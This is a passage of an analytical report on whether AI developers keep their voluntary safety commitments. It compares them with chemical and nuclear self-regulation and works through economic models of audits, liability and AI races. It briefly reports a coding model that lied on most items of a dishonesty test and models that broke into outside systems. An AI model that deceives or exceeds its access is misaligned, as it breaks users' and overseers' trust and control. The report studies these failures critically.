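Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and labelled it experimental. About three weeks later it published a short model card (a document describing a model's abilities and safety tests), and a fuller report followed towards the end of April. In August, 60 members of the UK Parliament signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. It had earlier said that it would publish documentation when the model left the experimental stage. But the public could already use the model, so the label made little difference to the risk. The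 Seoul commitments call for openness but set no deadline for it after a release, so the letter made a stronger case that Google had neglected the spirit of its promise than that it had broken it.

A similar argument followed in February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The update scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new safety evaluations after a "material increase in performance". According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked whether Google had published any. Google first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later added that it had run further evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week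 after the update, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on that model.

OpenAI's dispute that month concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework appeared to require that any model with that rating have safeguards against misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant the safeguards only for models that can also act on their own over long periods. It conceded that it had no robust way to measure that ability. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the wording was unambiguous.

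xAI had a number to meet. Its August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher argues that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a model that acts on a computer than in one that only talks. A limit on deployment that exempts whole kinds of model also needs to say so.

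A later complaint against OpenAI concerns missing risk tiers. In May 2026 the company published a Frontier Governance Framework, which provides for giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that by September OpenAI had assigned no tiers to GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, and had assessed them under an older framework that does not cover loss of control. California's law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied.

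### Promises that companies rewrote

Google's 2018 AI principles listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Google wrote the principles after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. The list seems to have cost Google business for a time. In October 2018 the company dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and partly because it lacked some required certifications.

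In February 2025 Google removed its 2018 list of AI uses it had said "we will not" pursue. Two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, wrote that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. It had said in 2018 that it would adapt its approach as it learned, but few readers would have expected it to remove the whole list. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had also gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses.

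Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. If Anthropic could not put those safeguards in place in time, it would pause development and deployment, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains.

Anthropic reported some of its lapses under this policy. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards, it also narrowed them in what it called a minor revision, so that the security standard no longer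 required protection against sophisticated insiders.

The larger change came on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- Evaluations often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove they were dangerous, and longer studies finished only after more powerful models had come out.
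- Governments had not acted as it had hoped, and US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- A single company might find the safeguards for the most capable models impossible. A RAND report had described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's spirit. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires regular risk reports, outside review of them in some circumstances, and a public roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared". The company has kept revising the policy, reaching version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

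Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and helped design its original policy, said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, because the alternative was a ruinous slowdown. He did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not sensibly bind itself while competitors were "blazing ahead".

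*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, says that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. On that reading, Anthropic broke no promise by rewriting its policy. The Seoul commitments are a harder case because they included a promise to hold back any model that exceeds the company's risk thresholds, with no exception for what competitors do. But Anthropic can change what that promise requires, without formally abandoning it, by rewriting its thresholds.

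Anthropic also offers rare evidence on whether a promise changed a company's behaviour. It says it built increasingly accurate filters for requests about chemical and biological weapons because it could not otherwise have met the standard in its own policy. This is the company's own account, but it names a specific result and the reasoning is believable. The rule worked while the burden of following it was moderate, but Anthropic gave it up before reaching the levels where it expected that burden to be very high.

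### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak of toxic gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US chemical industry faced public anger and the threat of stricter laws. Its trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with Responsible Care, a programme every member had to adopt. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution, handling chemicals safely and talking to people near their plants. In the early years they largely assessed their own progress.

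A federal law required plants to report their toxic emissions whether or not their owners belonged to the programme, so researchers could check the results. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used these reports to compare members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. Members could truthfully say they were polluting less, but non-members were cutting their emissions too, and King and Lenox found no sign that members improved faster. Some of their results suggested that members improved more slowly. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation while doing little.

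Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, re-examined the question using data up to 2001 and methods that accounted for companies choosing whether to join, and found a worse result for the programme. Plants whose owners took part raised their air pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Over the same years, pollution across all the plants studied fell by about 4% a year.

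The same two economists found a very different result for accidents in a companion paper, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013). They estimated that taking part in Responsible Care cut the likelihood of an accident by more than two-thirds. One plausible explanation is that an explosion damages the owner's plant and makes the news, while slightly higher emissions do a little harm to many people, who may never notice. If so, a voluntary programme may work best against harms that also hurt the company. By that reasoning, AI developers would be more likely to keep promises about protecting model weights than promises about bias, since a stolen model is a direct loss to its owner.

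The association did not require members to obtain outside certification until 2005, after the period these studies cover, so the studies cannot show what certification changed. Some evidence comes from another scheme, ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that requires outside audits. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) found that US plants certified to ISO 14001 reduced their emissions faster than other plants. This suggests that an outside check can help even when the auditor cannot impose a penalty, although ISO 14001 also differs from Responsible Care in other ways.

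AI has no equivalent of the chemical industry's emissions reports. Wang and colleagues had to rely on what companies chose to publish, and companies that never signed would have had even less reason to publish such information. Without a measure of harm that covers both signatories and non-signatories, AI companies can claim credit for improvements that would have happened anyway, much as chemical companies could.

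### Peer review among nuclear operators

Self-regulation has a more encouraging record in US nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year the companies that ran nuclear plants had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Joseph Rees tells its story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other operators. The team watches people work, compares what it sees with INPO's standards and rates the plant. The reports are not public, but chief executives learn how each other's plants did at a closed annual meeting, where a poor rating is embarrassing because the others understand what it means. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

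Measures of reactor safety improved a great deal. The average US reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. INPO was not solely responsible, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island.

Rees himself says the regulator was important to INPO's success. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but too little changed. In March 1987 the regulator closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's peer pressure had more force after the closure. It told the company's board bluntly that its management was failing, and the top executives soon left.

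AI developers have some of the conditions that helped INPO. There are only a few leading companies, and their senior staff know one another's work. The companies also share some of the consequences when one of them fails. After three developers disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, six companies signed an accord at the White House. Rees's title refers to this kind of dependence among nuclear operators, who believed that another accident anywhere could close every plant in the country.

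Competition is the most important difference. In the 1980s most US electricity companies were regional monopolies, so an operator that shut a reactor for repairs did not lose customers to a rival, and it could share its methods freely. An AI developer that delays a model may lose customers within weeks, which is the pressure Kaplan described. Developers also have trade secrets to protect from the people best qualified to inspect them.

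AI safety is also harder to measure than nuclear safety. A nuclear inspector can count unplanned shutdowns and workers' radiation doses, but Anthropic, with full access to its own models, often could not tell whether they had crossed a threshold it had written. Inspectors from a rival company would face the same uncertainty and would have reasons to decide unclear cases against the company they were inspecting.

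Finally, INPO had a regulator behind it that could close a plant, whereas no US agency licenses frontier models. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have been discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed the idea in a July 2026 essay and modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US stockbrokers. That authority is private, but brokers that deal with the public must generally join it. It can fine them or expel them from the business, and a federal agency supervises it. An AI body that companies could leave at will would have much less power over its members.

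## Why visible compliance can leave harm unchanged

Suppose a hospital wants software that decides which X-rays its radiologists look at first. It will only buy from a vendor that describes how the system works and reports its average accuracy. One vendor does both truthfully, but its software often puts children's fractures too low in the queue. The vendor could fix most of these errors with a few months' work, but the hospital doesn't ask about children, so the vendor makes the sale without fixing them.

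Proxy compliance means that a vendor meets the visible requirement but does not do enough to reduce the harm. This makes published evidence hard to interpret. For example, a company could earn many of the points in Wang and colleagues' scoring of the White House commitments while its products kept causing the same harm.

### Lying, honest failure and ethics washing

The X-ray vendor reported its accuracy figure truthfully, so the hospital would get the same figure if it repeated the test. It could have caught an inflated figure that way.

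This would be an honest failure if the vendor had spent the months on children's X-rays and the errors had persisted anyway. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, a review of research on organisations, distinguishes a gap between policy and practice, where an organisation ignores its own rule, from a gap between means and ends, where it follows the rule but the rule does little to achieve its purpose. Honest failure and proxy compliance can both leave a gap between means and ends, but in proxy compliance the company could have done something more effective and chose not to. Outsiders can rarely tell the two apart unless they learn what the company knew and what a fix would have cost.

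Ethics washing concerns what a company says about itself. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, describe it as advertising a commitment to ethics without sufficiently acting on it. Schultz, Conti and Seele (2024), in *Digital ethicswashing*, put more emphasis on misleading communication that creates an impression of ethical AI without substance. The X-ray vendor only filled in a form and made no claims about ethics. If it advertised the completed form as proof of how much it cares about patients, that would also be ethics washing.

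Biddle and colleagues' main example is an outside council on AI ethics that Google announced in March 2019. Its unpaid members were to meet four times a year, and Google's research teams could ignore their advice. Google dissolved the council after nine days, amid criticism of its membership. Biddle and colleagues consider an ethics office merely symbolic unless it has power within the organisation. An office has power if it helps other departments cope with uncertainty, would be hard to replace, and is central enough that removing it would cause real disruption. The same test would suit the safety teams promised under the 2026 accord. If a company could abolish its team without delaying any release, the team would satisfy the accord but have no power.

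### A vendor, a customer and a regulator

Why would a vendor stop at the visible requirement? Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, answer with a mathematical model in which nobody lies and everyone acts in their own interest. Events happen in this order:

1. The vendor chooses how open to inspection its system will be and how much harm to prevent.
2. The customer buys if the system is open enough to meet its purchasing rules, then chooses how closely to monitor it.
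3. Harm occurs or it doesn't. If it does, the regulator can penalise the vendor, but only with usable evidence.

The vendor moves first, so it takes into account how the customer will respond.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Chance of harm if the vendor prevents nothing | 0.6 |
| e | Prevention: how far the vendor lowers that chance | The vendor chooses |
| t | Openness to inspection, from 0 to 1 | The vendor chooses, but the customer requires at least 0.2 |
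| m | How closely the customer monitors | The customer chooses |
| p | Chance of usable evidence | Depends on t and m |
| s | Cost of switching to another vendor | 9 or 1 |
| Δ | Extra exposure to penalties from independent audits | 0 or 1 |
| F | Size of the penalty | 1 |
| k | How quickly prevention becomes expensive | 1 |

The full model has several more weights, such as the customer's losses from harm. They all equal 1 in the example, so the equations below leave them out. The chance of harm is what remains after prevention, and it can't fall below zero:

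chance of harm = θ − e

Evidence comes from the vendor's openness and the customer's monitoring:

p = 1 − exp(−t − m)

The exponential function exp(−x) equals 1 when x is zero and shrinks towards 0 as x grows. With no openness and no monitoring there is no evidence, and each extra bit of either adds less evidence than the one before.

Monitoring takes effort, and it pays off only if the customer can use what it finds, for example to get compensation or to threaten to leave. That threat is weak if the hospital has built its whole workflow around the software. In the model, switching costs reduce the share of its losses that the customer can recover to 1/(1 + s). The customer monitors up to the point where a little more would cost as much as it brings in:

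m = (θ − e) × 1/(1 + s) × exp(−t − m)

Openness costs the vendor money and helps to produce evidence against it, so the vendor offers exactly the 0.2 that the customer requires.

Prevention also costs money, and each extra bit costs more than the last. It brings the vendor two gains. Harm becomes less likely, so the vendor is less likely to pay a penalty. A safer product also gives the customer less reason to monitor, which makes evidence scarcer. The vendor stops where the cost of a little more prevention equals these gains:

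e = (F/k) × [p + (1 − p) × m/(1 + m) + Δ]

The first p in the brackets is the gain from less harm, and the middle term is the gain from less monitoring. If the formula gives a value above θ, the vendor prevents all the harm.

Burnat and Davidson compare the result with the level of prevention that would be best for society. In the example, that level is the full 0.6, because harm costs society 1 and even the last bit of prevention costs only 0.6 per unit. They define proxy compliance as stopping at the required openness while preventing less than that level. This definition is broad enough to include a vendor that falls only slightly short.

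### The example worked through

Take a customer with high switching costs (s = 9) and no independent audit (Δ = 0). Monitoring depends on prevention and prevention depends on monitoring, so the two equations have to be solved together. The answer is m = 0.030 and e = 0.228, which the equations confirm:

- **Harm:** 0.6 − 0.228 = 0.372.
- **Monitoring:** the customer can recover only a tenth of its losses, so m = 0.372 × 0.1 × exp(−0.230) = 0.372 × 0.1 × 0.795 = 0.030.
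- **Evidence:** p = 1 − 0.795 = 0.205.
- **Prevention:** e = 0.205 + 0.795 × 0.030/1.030 = 0.205 + 0.023 = 0.228.

If harm occurs, the chance of usable evidence is only about one in five. The vendor therefore expects to pay about a fifth of the harm's cost to society, so it prevents far less harm than it should.

| Setting | Openness | Monitoring | Prevention | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
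| High switching costs, no audit | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Lower switching costs, no audit | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Lower switching costs and independent audit | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The vendor's openness is the same in every row. A purchasing officer who compared only the paperwork would see no difference between a vendor whose product has a 37% chance of causing harm and one whose product is safe.

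Cutting switching costs from 9 to 1 lets the customer recover half its losses. The customer then monitors more than three times as closely, and the chance of harm falls by about 27%. Adding the audit raises the vendor's exposure so much that preventing all the harm becomes its cheapest option. The customer then stops monitoring because there is no harm left to find.

Most of the reduction in harm comes from the audit. Burnat and Davidson calculate that an audit exposure of 0.42 would be enough to bring harm to zero in this example, whatever the switching costs. Their equations also imply that the customer could get the same result alone by requiring an openness of about 0.92 instead of 0.2, provided the vendor still found the sale worthwhile. So paperwork can reduce harm in this model if it produces enough evidence, but the X-ray vendor's two documents produced very little.

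### Why liability for outcomes works when detection is weak

A penalty that depends on evidence of harm is a much weaker deterrent when that evidence is unlikely to emerge. If the chance is one in five, the vendor saves, on average, only a fifth of the penalty for each harm it prevents. It also has a reason to keep that chance low.

Under outcome-linked liability, the vendor pays when harm occurs, whether or not anyone can show what it did wrong. In the model, this adds a term to the prevention equation equal to the expected payment when harm occurs, divided by k. The term doesn't depend on openness or monitoring, so the vendor can't shrink it by being harder to inspect. With high switching costs and no audit, an expected payment of 0.2 would raise prevention from 0.23 to about 0.41 and cut the chance of harm from 0.37 to about 0.19.

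The X-ray vendor would then have to worry about every child whose treatment came too late, even if the hospital never investigated how the software ranks children's X-rays. But someone would still have to notice the injury and connect it to the software. Burnat and Davidson describe this kind of liability as a benchmark, because claimants usually have to prove more than harm under actual law.

### When competitors make promises to each other

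The vendor in this model has no competitors, yet competition is a common reason for AI developers to weaken their promises. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which two developers race to complete 100 steps of work. Safe work costs money and proceeds at a speed of 1, while unsafe work avoids that cost and proceeds at 1.5. The first to finish wins a prize of 10,000, which they split if they tie. But a winner that worked unsafely may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

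Suppose the risk of disaster is 60%. Leaving aside some small costs and income along the way, each developer can expect these average winnings per round:

| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer works safely** | 50 | 0 |
| **Developer works unsafely** | 60 | 30 |

A developer earns more by working unsafely, whatever its rival does. Yet two unsafe developers earn 30 each, while two safe ones would earn 50 each. If unsafe work is v times as fast as safe work, this conflict between individual and joint interests arises at risks between 1 − 1/v and 1 − 1/(3v), or between 33% and 78% when v is 1.5. Below this range, both developers do better on average if both work unsafely. Above it, safe work tends to prevail without intervention.

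Han and colleagues then let the developers promise each other to work safely. The promise takes effect only if both make it. They compare five strategies, shown here with their abbreviations:

| Strategy | Promises? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcer (PS) | Yes | Works safely if the rival promises too, otherwise unsafely; punishes a rival that breaks the promise |
| Free-rider (AS-in) | Yes | Does the same but never punishes |
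| Cheat (AU-in) | Yes | Works unsafely anyway |
| Independent safe developer (AS-out) | No | Always works safely |
| Open risk-taker (AU-out) | No | Always works unsafely, which breaks no promise |

In a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whoever earns more, open risk-takers dominate when the risk is low, and independent safe developers dominate when it is high. Enforcers dominate at intermediate risk, in the lower part of the range where individual and joint interests conflict.

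Enforcers can hold off open risk-takers without punishing them. At a 60% risk, two enforcers earn 50 each. An enforcer that meets an open risk-taker also works unsafely, so both earn 30. The risk-taker could have earned 60 against a safe rival.

Cheats are a bigger threat because they trick their partners into working safely, so punishing them matters. Punishment lowers a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, but it also slows the punisher. If it slows the punisher by 0.3, to 0.7, the punisher stays ahead of the cheat. If it slows the punisher by 1, the punisher stops and the cheat wins. Han and colleagues found that cheats can survive when punishing others slows the punisher this much. An outside institution can punish cheats instead, with similar results. This does less good if it slows cheats by only 0.5, which leaves them as fast as a safe developer.

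This makes one kind of retreat from AI pledges look more reasonable, which is to make a promise to pause depend on what competitors do. In the game, a conditional promise stops open risk-takers from exploiting safe developers. But it works there because the other side has made the same promise and will suffer for breaking it, whereas the AI developers have no such agreement with each other.

Han and colleagues also compare this arrangement with punishing all unsafe work, whether or not the developer made a promise. They call that over-regulation when the risk is low, because it discourages risks that are beneficial on average. This conclusion depends on who bears the harm. In the game, a developer loses only its own winnings in a disaster, so a 30% risk of disaster can count as beneficial innovation. If patients or the public were also hurt, safe work would become best for everyone at a much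 lower risk of disaster, and letting companies opt out would be harder to justify.

### How well the vendor model fits

Neither model is fitted to data. Their numbers show how a mechanism could work, but they can't be used to estimate how much harm an audit or a sanction would prevent in practice.

Some evidence on audits from the chemical industry is discouraging. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that the outside certification that Responsible Care required from 2005 had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either.

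Burnat and Davidson can reply to this kind of evidence that an audit itself becomes proxy compliance, and adds little to Δ, if the auditor and the company both benefit from looking rigorous. That is plausible, but it risks making the theory impossible to refute, since anyone could explain away a failed audit as not independent enough. A fair test would have to measure independence in advance, for example by checking whether auditors can get access without the company's permission and publish what they find.

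In the model, audits also work only if there is a penalty, because the prevention equation gives zero when F is zero, however good the evidence is. The 2026 accord sets no penalty, so on this model its outside auditors would change nothing unless their findings led to consequences from elsewhere, such as a court or regulator.

Companies that face no legal penalty still prevent some harm, often to protect their reputations. Burnat and Davidson do not account for reputation, but they acknowledge that it could either strengthen enforcement or entrench symbolic compliance. The effect probably depends on what the public can see. Reputation works much like outcome-linked liability if customers leave after a visible accident, but it rewards paperwork if they judge vendors by their certificates. This could help explain why Responsible Care did more to prevent accidents than pollution.

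The customer in the model also has no alternative vendor. The customer can see how much harm the vendor prevents, but buys as long as the vendor meets the openness requirement. A real hospital that knew about the problem with children's fractures might choose a competitor. The model therefore fits best when buyers have few options or can't judge safety for themselves.

### Who would impose the sanction?

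In Han and colleagues' game, a developer can see when its partner works unsafely and can slow that partner down. AI companies can do neither reliably. Suppose a developer noticed only one unsafe step in five, roughly the chance of evidence in the vendor model's first case. Punishment would then cut a cheat's average speed from 1.5 to about 1.3, which is still faster than safe work. A seemingly strong sanction can therefore be too weak if the suspected company controls most of the evidence.

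Somebody also has to be willing to punish cheats, and each developer would prefer to leave that to the others, as the free-riders do. Han and colleagues suggest damaging a cheat's public reputation or using legal contracts, but a company that accuses a rival may look self-interested. Competition law could be another obstacle. Gan (2026) notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that even the 2026 accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns.

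*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some support to the game's picture of how competitors behave. In the experiment, 338 people recruited online played a similar race in pairs. The researchers expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk of losing their winnings was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. An analysis not planned in advance found that people were more likely to play unsafely after their opponent had done so, and falling behind also seemed to push them towards risk. If companies react in the same way, one broken promise could lead to several more. But the players could not make commitments or punish each other, so the experiment doesn't show whether sanctions would stop this.

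The result also depends on who suffers from a disaster. In Gan's model, a catastrophe caused by one AI lab destroys the value of every lab. Each lab still has a reason to race, because it counts only its own share of the danger but keeps the full advantage of speed. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold. In an illustrative scenario with three labs, racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one lab slows to the pace that would be best for all three, the chance falls to 57%. If a binding rule holds all three to that pace, it falls to 6%. More safety work would help only partly. If every lab raised the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5% to 25%, the labs would also race faster, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 54%.

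Other researchers are less pessimistic about restraint without sanctions. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms and finds that the leader may do best to pause until safety research or its rival catches up. But racing can persist in the model even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises models of AI races for concentrating on winner-takes-all contests. Developers can also share safety tests or agree in advance to share extraordinary profits, which would make winning less important and give each of them less to gain from breaking a promise.

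## Awards, certificates and public rankings

A hospital that can't test a vendor's software may rely on outside opinions, such as an award for ethical AI, a certificate from an auditor or a good grade in a published ranking. These come from different processes, though they look similar on a sales page. Award judges choose among the organisations that entered. A certificate is an assessor's statement that an organisation or product meets a written standard. Published rankings score companies whether or not they asked to be included.

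| | Award | Certificate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the process? | The entrant, or someone who nominates it | The company that wants the certificate | The outside body |
| Who pays? | The organiser, sponsors, entrants or winners | The company | The outside body and its funders |
| What evidence do assessors see? | Mostly the entrant's own account | Internal documents, records and interviews | Public documents and survey answers |
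| Does anyone publish the failures? | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, as low scores |
| Can the recognition be withdrawn? | Often there is no procedure | Yes, and it also expires | A new edition replaces the old score |

Schemes differ, but most organisers announce only the winners or a shortlist, so a buyer usually can't tell whether the judges rejected an unlisted vendor or the vendor never entered.

### Four award schemes

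The UK government launched a prize in June 2026 for organisations whose use of AI benefits their workers. Firms, workers, trade unions and investors could nominate themselves or others, according to ICAEW's *Prize to recognise worker-focused AI adoption to continue despite government changes* (2026). The government plans to publish a list of 50 organisations and choose three overall winners. Nominations closed on 7 October, a week later than planned, and by early December the government had not announced the list or the winners.

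Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, chairs the judging panel for the Pro-Worker AI Adoption Prize. The other judges are the chief executive of the insurer Admiral and the general secretary of the Prospect trade union, so workers have some representation. On the nomination form, the organisers asked for evidence of the benefits to workers and for the steps taken to involve them. But the government's guidance, *Pro-Worker AI Adoption Prize* (2026), also lists AI that "increases productivity" as an example, and higher productivity may benefit only the employer.

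The prize is partly meant to spread the use of AI, since the guidance describes low awareness of possible uses as a main barrier to adoption. Business school professors will write case studies of the three winners, and universities can use them for free. These could help employers copy good practice. Case studies of failures might teach employers more about avoiding harm, but a prize for success is unlikely to produce them.

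Precision ALS won both the responsible AI and ethics category and the overall award at Ireland's AI Awards in 2026. The project looks for patterns in how motor neurone disease progresses, so that researchers can match patients with treatments. *Precision ALS named overall winner at AI Awards 2026* (Kitson, 2026) lists the project's safeguards for patient data: collecting as little as possible, restricting access, independent validation and expert oversight.

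These are sensible measures, but outsiders can't examine how the judges compared them with other entrants' measures. At least three volunteer judges score each category from online applications alone, and AI Ireland, the organiser, keeps the scores private. It also tells applicants not to submit data about any person or group. This protects privacy but could also keep out evidence that a system works worse for one group than for another. Entry is free, and the rules include no way to withdraw an award. Microsoft Ireland has sponsored the awards since 2018, as RTÉ reported. Nothing suggests that this influenced the judging, although Microsoft gains from publicity for successful uses of AI.

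The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, runs a more international scheme, the *AI for Good Impact Awards*, for projects that help people, the planet or the economy. The third edition will open in January 2027, and the finalists will present their projects publicly before the final judging. Judges consider innovation, impact, contribution to global challenges, sustainability and ethics. The 2025 winners included CareNX, an Indian company that uses AI to make pregnancies safer. Its product may well prevent harm, but to credit the award for that, the ITU would have to show that CareNX or another entrant made its product safer in order to win.

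Commercial organisers can also earn money from the winners. The trade publication Computing offered 2025 winners of its UK IT Industry Awards three packages, at £5,000, £10,000 and £15,000 plus tax. According to UK IT Industry Awards' *Winners Packages*, each included a winner's logo and publicity, and the most expensive added 100 sales leads. In 2026 Computing started separate awards for AI and software development, with 18 categories, none specifically for responsible AI. In *2026 Winners*, Computing also invites those winners to book a package.

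Winners buy these packages after the judging, so the sales are not evidence that anyone bought a prize. But the sales give the organiser a reason to create many categories and to favour companies with money for advertising. If the organiser later withdrew a prize, it would also disappoint a customer.

### What earns points

The published criteria show how much an AI award depends on responsible conduct. Three schemes besides the Irish and UN ones are worth comparing. *How to Win the AI Game Changer of the Year Award* (British Business Excellence Awards, 2026) advises entrants on a general business prize. Elsevier hosts the *Responsible AI in Healthcare Awards* for clinicians and institutions in India. *Who should enter the 'Best Consideration of Ethics and Governance in AI'* (Cloud Awards) describes a category devoted to ethics.

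| Award | What judges score | Place of responsible conduct |
|---|---|---|
| AI Awards Ireland, general criteria | Solution 50%, impact 30%, business problem 10%, vision 10% | No separate points |
| British Business Excellence Awards, AI prize | Leadership and innovation 30%, staff and customers 25%, finances 25%, wider purpose 20% | One part of the last 20% |
| Responsible AI in Healthcare Awards | Impact 30%, responsible AI 20%, innovation 20%, evidence 20%, transparency 10% | 30%, counting transparency |
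| ITU awards | Five criteria, with no published weights | One of the five |
| Cloud Awards, ethics category | Innovation, impact, scalability, user experience, relevance | Privacy, governance and ethical framework "not formally scored" |

The Irish criteria vary by category, so the judges of the ethics prize may use different weights. AI Awards' *Scoring Criteria* gives only the general weights, which split the 50 points for the solution into 20 for tools and techniques, 15 for complexity and 15 for originality. In the Indian scheme, an entry with no points for responsible AI could still score 80 out of 100 and might win an award with "responsible AI" in its name.

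The Cloud Awards score ethics under "impact", where entrants must show how their approach to ethics and governance has helped customers. Customers are the people who bought the software, so a job applicant or a patient harmed by it would not count under that heading.

Winners tend to present an award as evidence of more than the judges can have checked. When the digital agency Calvium won a prize for responsible and ethical AI in 2026, its announcement described the principles it says it follows in all its work and invited organisations to get in touch. Calvium may follow them carefully, but the announcement gives no error rates or complaints that would let a potential client judge.

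### What an award tells a buyer

An award's value as evidence depends on how often irresponsible companies win it. Suppose 1,000 vendors enter and 300 are responsible. The judges are somewhat able to recognise responsible vendors, so 40% of those win a prize, compared with 20% of the rest.

| | Enter | Win | Do not win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible | 300 | 120 | 180 |
| Not responsible | 700 | 140 | 560 |
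| Total | 1,000 | 260 | 740 |

A buyer who picks an award winner has a 46% chance (120/260) of getting a responsible vendor, compared with 30% for a buyer who picks an entrant at random. The award is therefore informative, but most winners are still irresponsible because irresponsible entrants far outnumbered responsible ones.

In symbols, let r be the share of entrants that are responsible, a the share of those that win, and b the share of the others that win:

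probability that a winner is responsible = ra / (ra + (1 − r)b)

An award would be strong evidence of responsibility only if the judges were far stricter. For 80% of winners to be responsible, judges who reward 40% of the responsible entrants could reward only about 4% of the others. That would be hard for judges who read only what entrants write about themselves, because an irresponsible vendor can hire someone to write a convincing entry.

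Vendors can also enter several awards. Suppose each vendor in the example enters five, and the judges of each award decide independently, with the same success rates. About 92% of the responsible vendors and 67% of the others would win at least one. The chance that an "award-winning" vendor is responsible would then fall to 37%. Entry fees limit multiple entries only for small companies. Newsweek charged between $699 and $999 per entry for its AI Impact Awards in 2025, so five entries at the early rate cost $3,495.

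The result also depends on who enters. If irresponsible vendors enter more often because they are keener to improve their image, responsible vendors might make up 30% of the market but only 15% of entrants. With the original success rates, a winner would then have a 26% chance of being responsible, so a buyer would do better to pick a vendor at random from the whole market.

Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011) compared websites that had a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe with sites that did not. The certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. Untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe's requirements did too little to keep them out.

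### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

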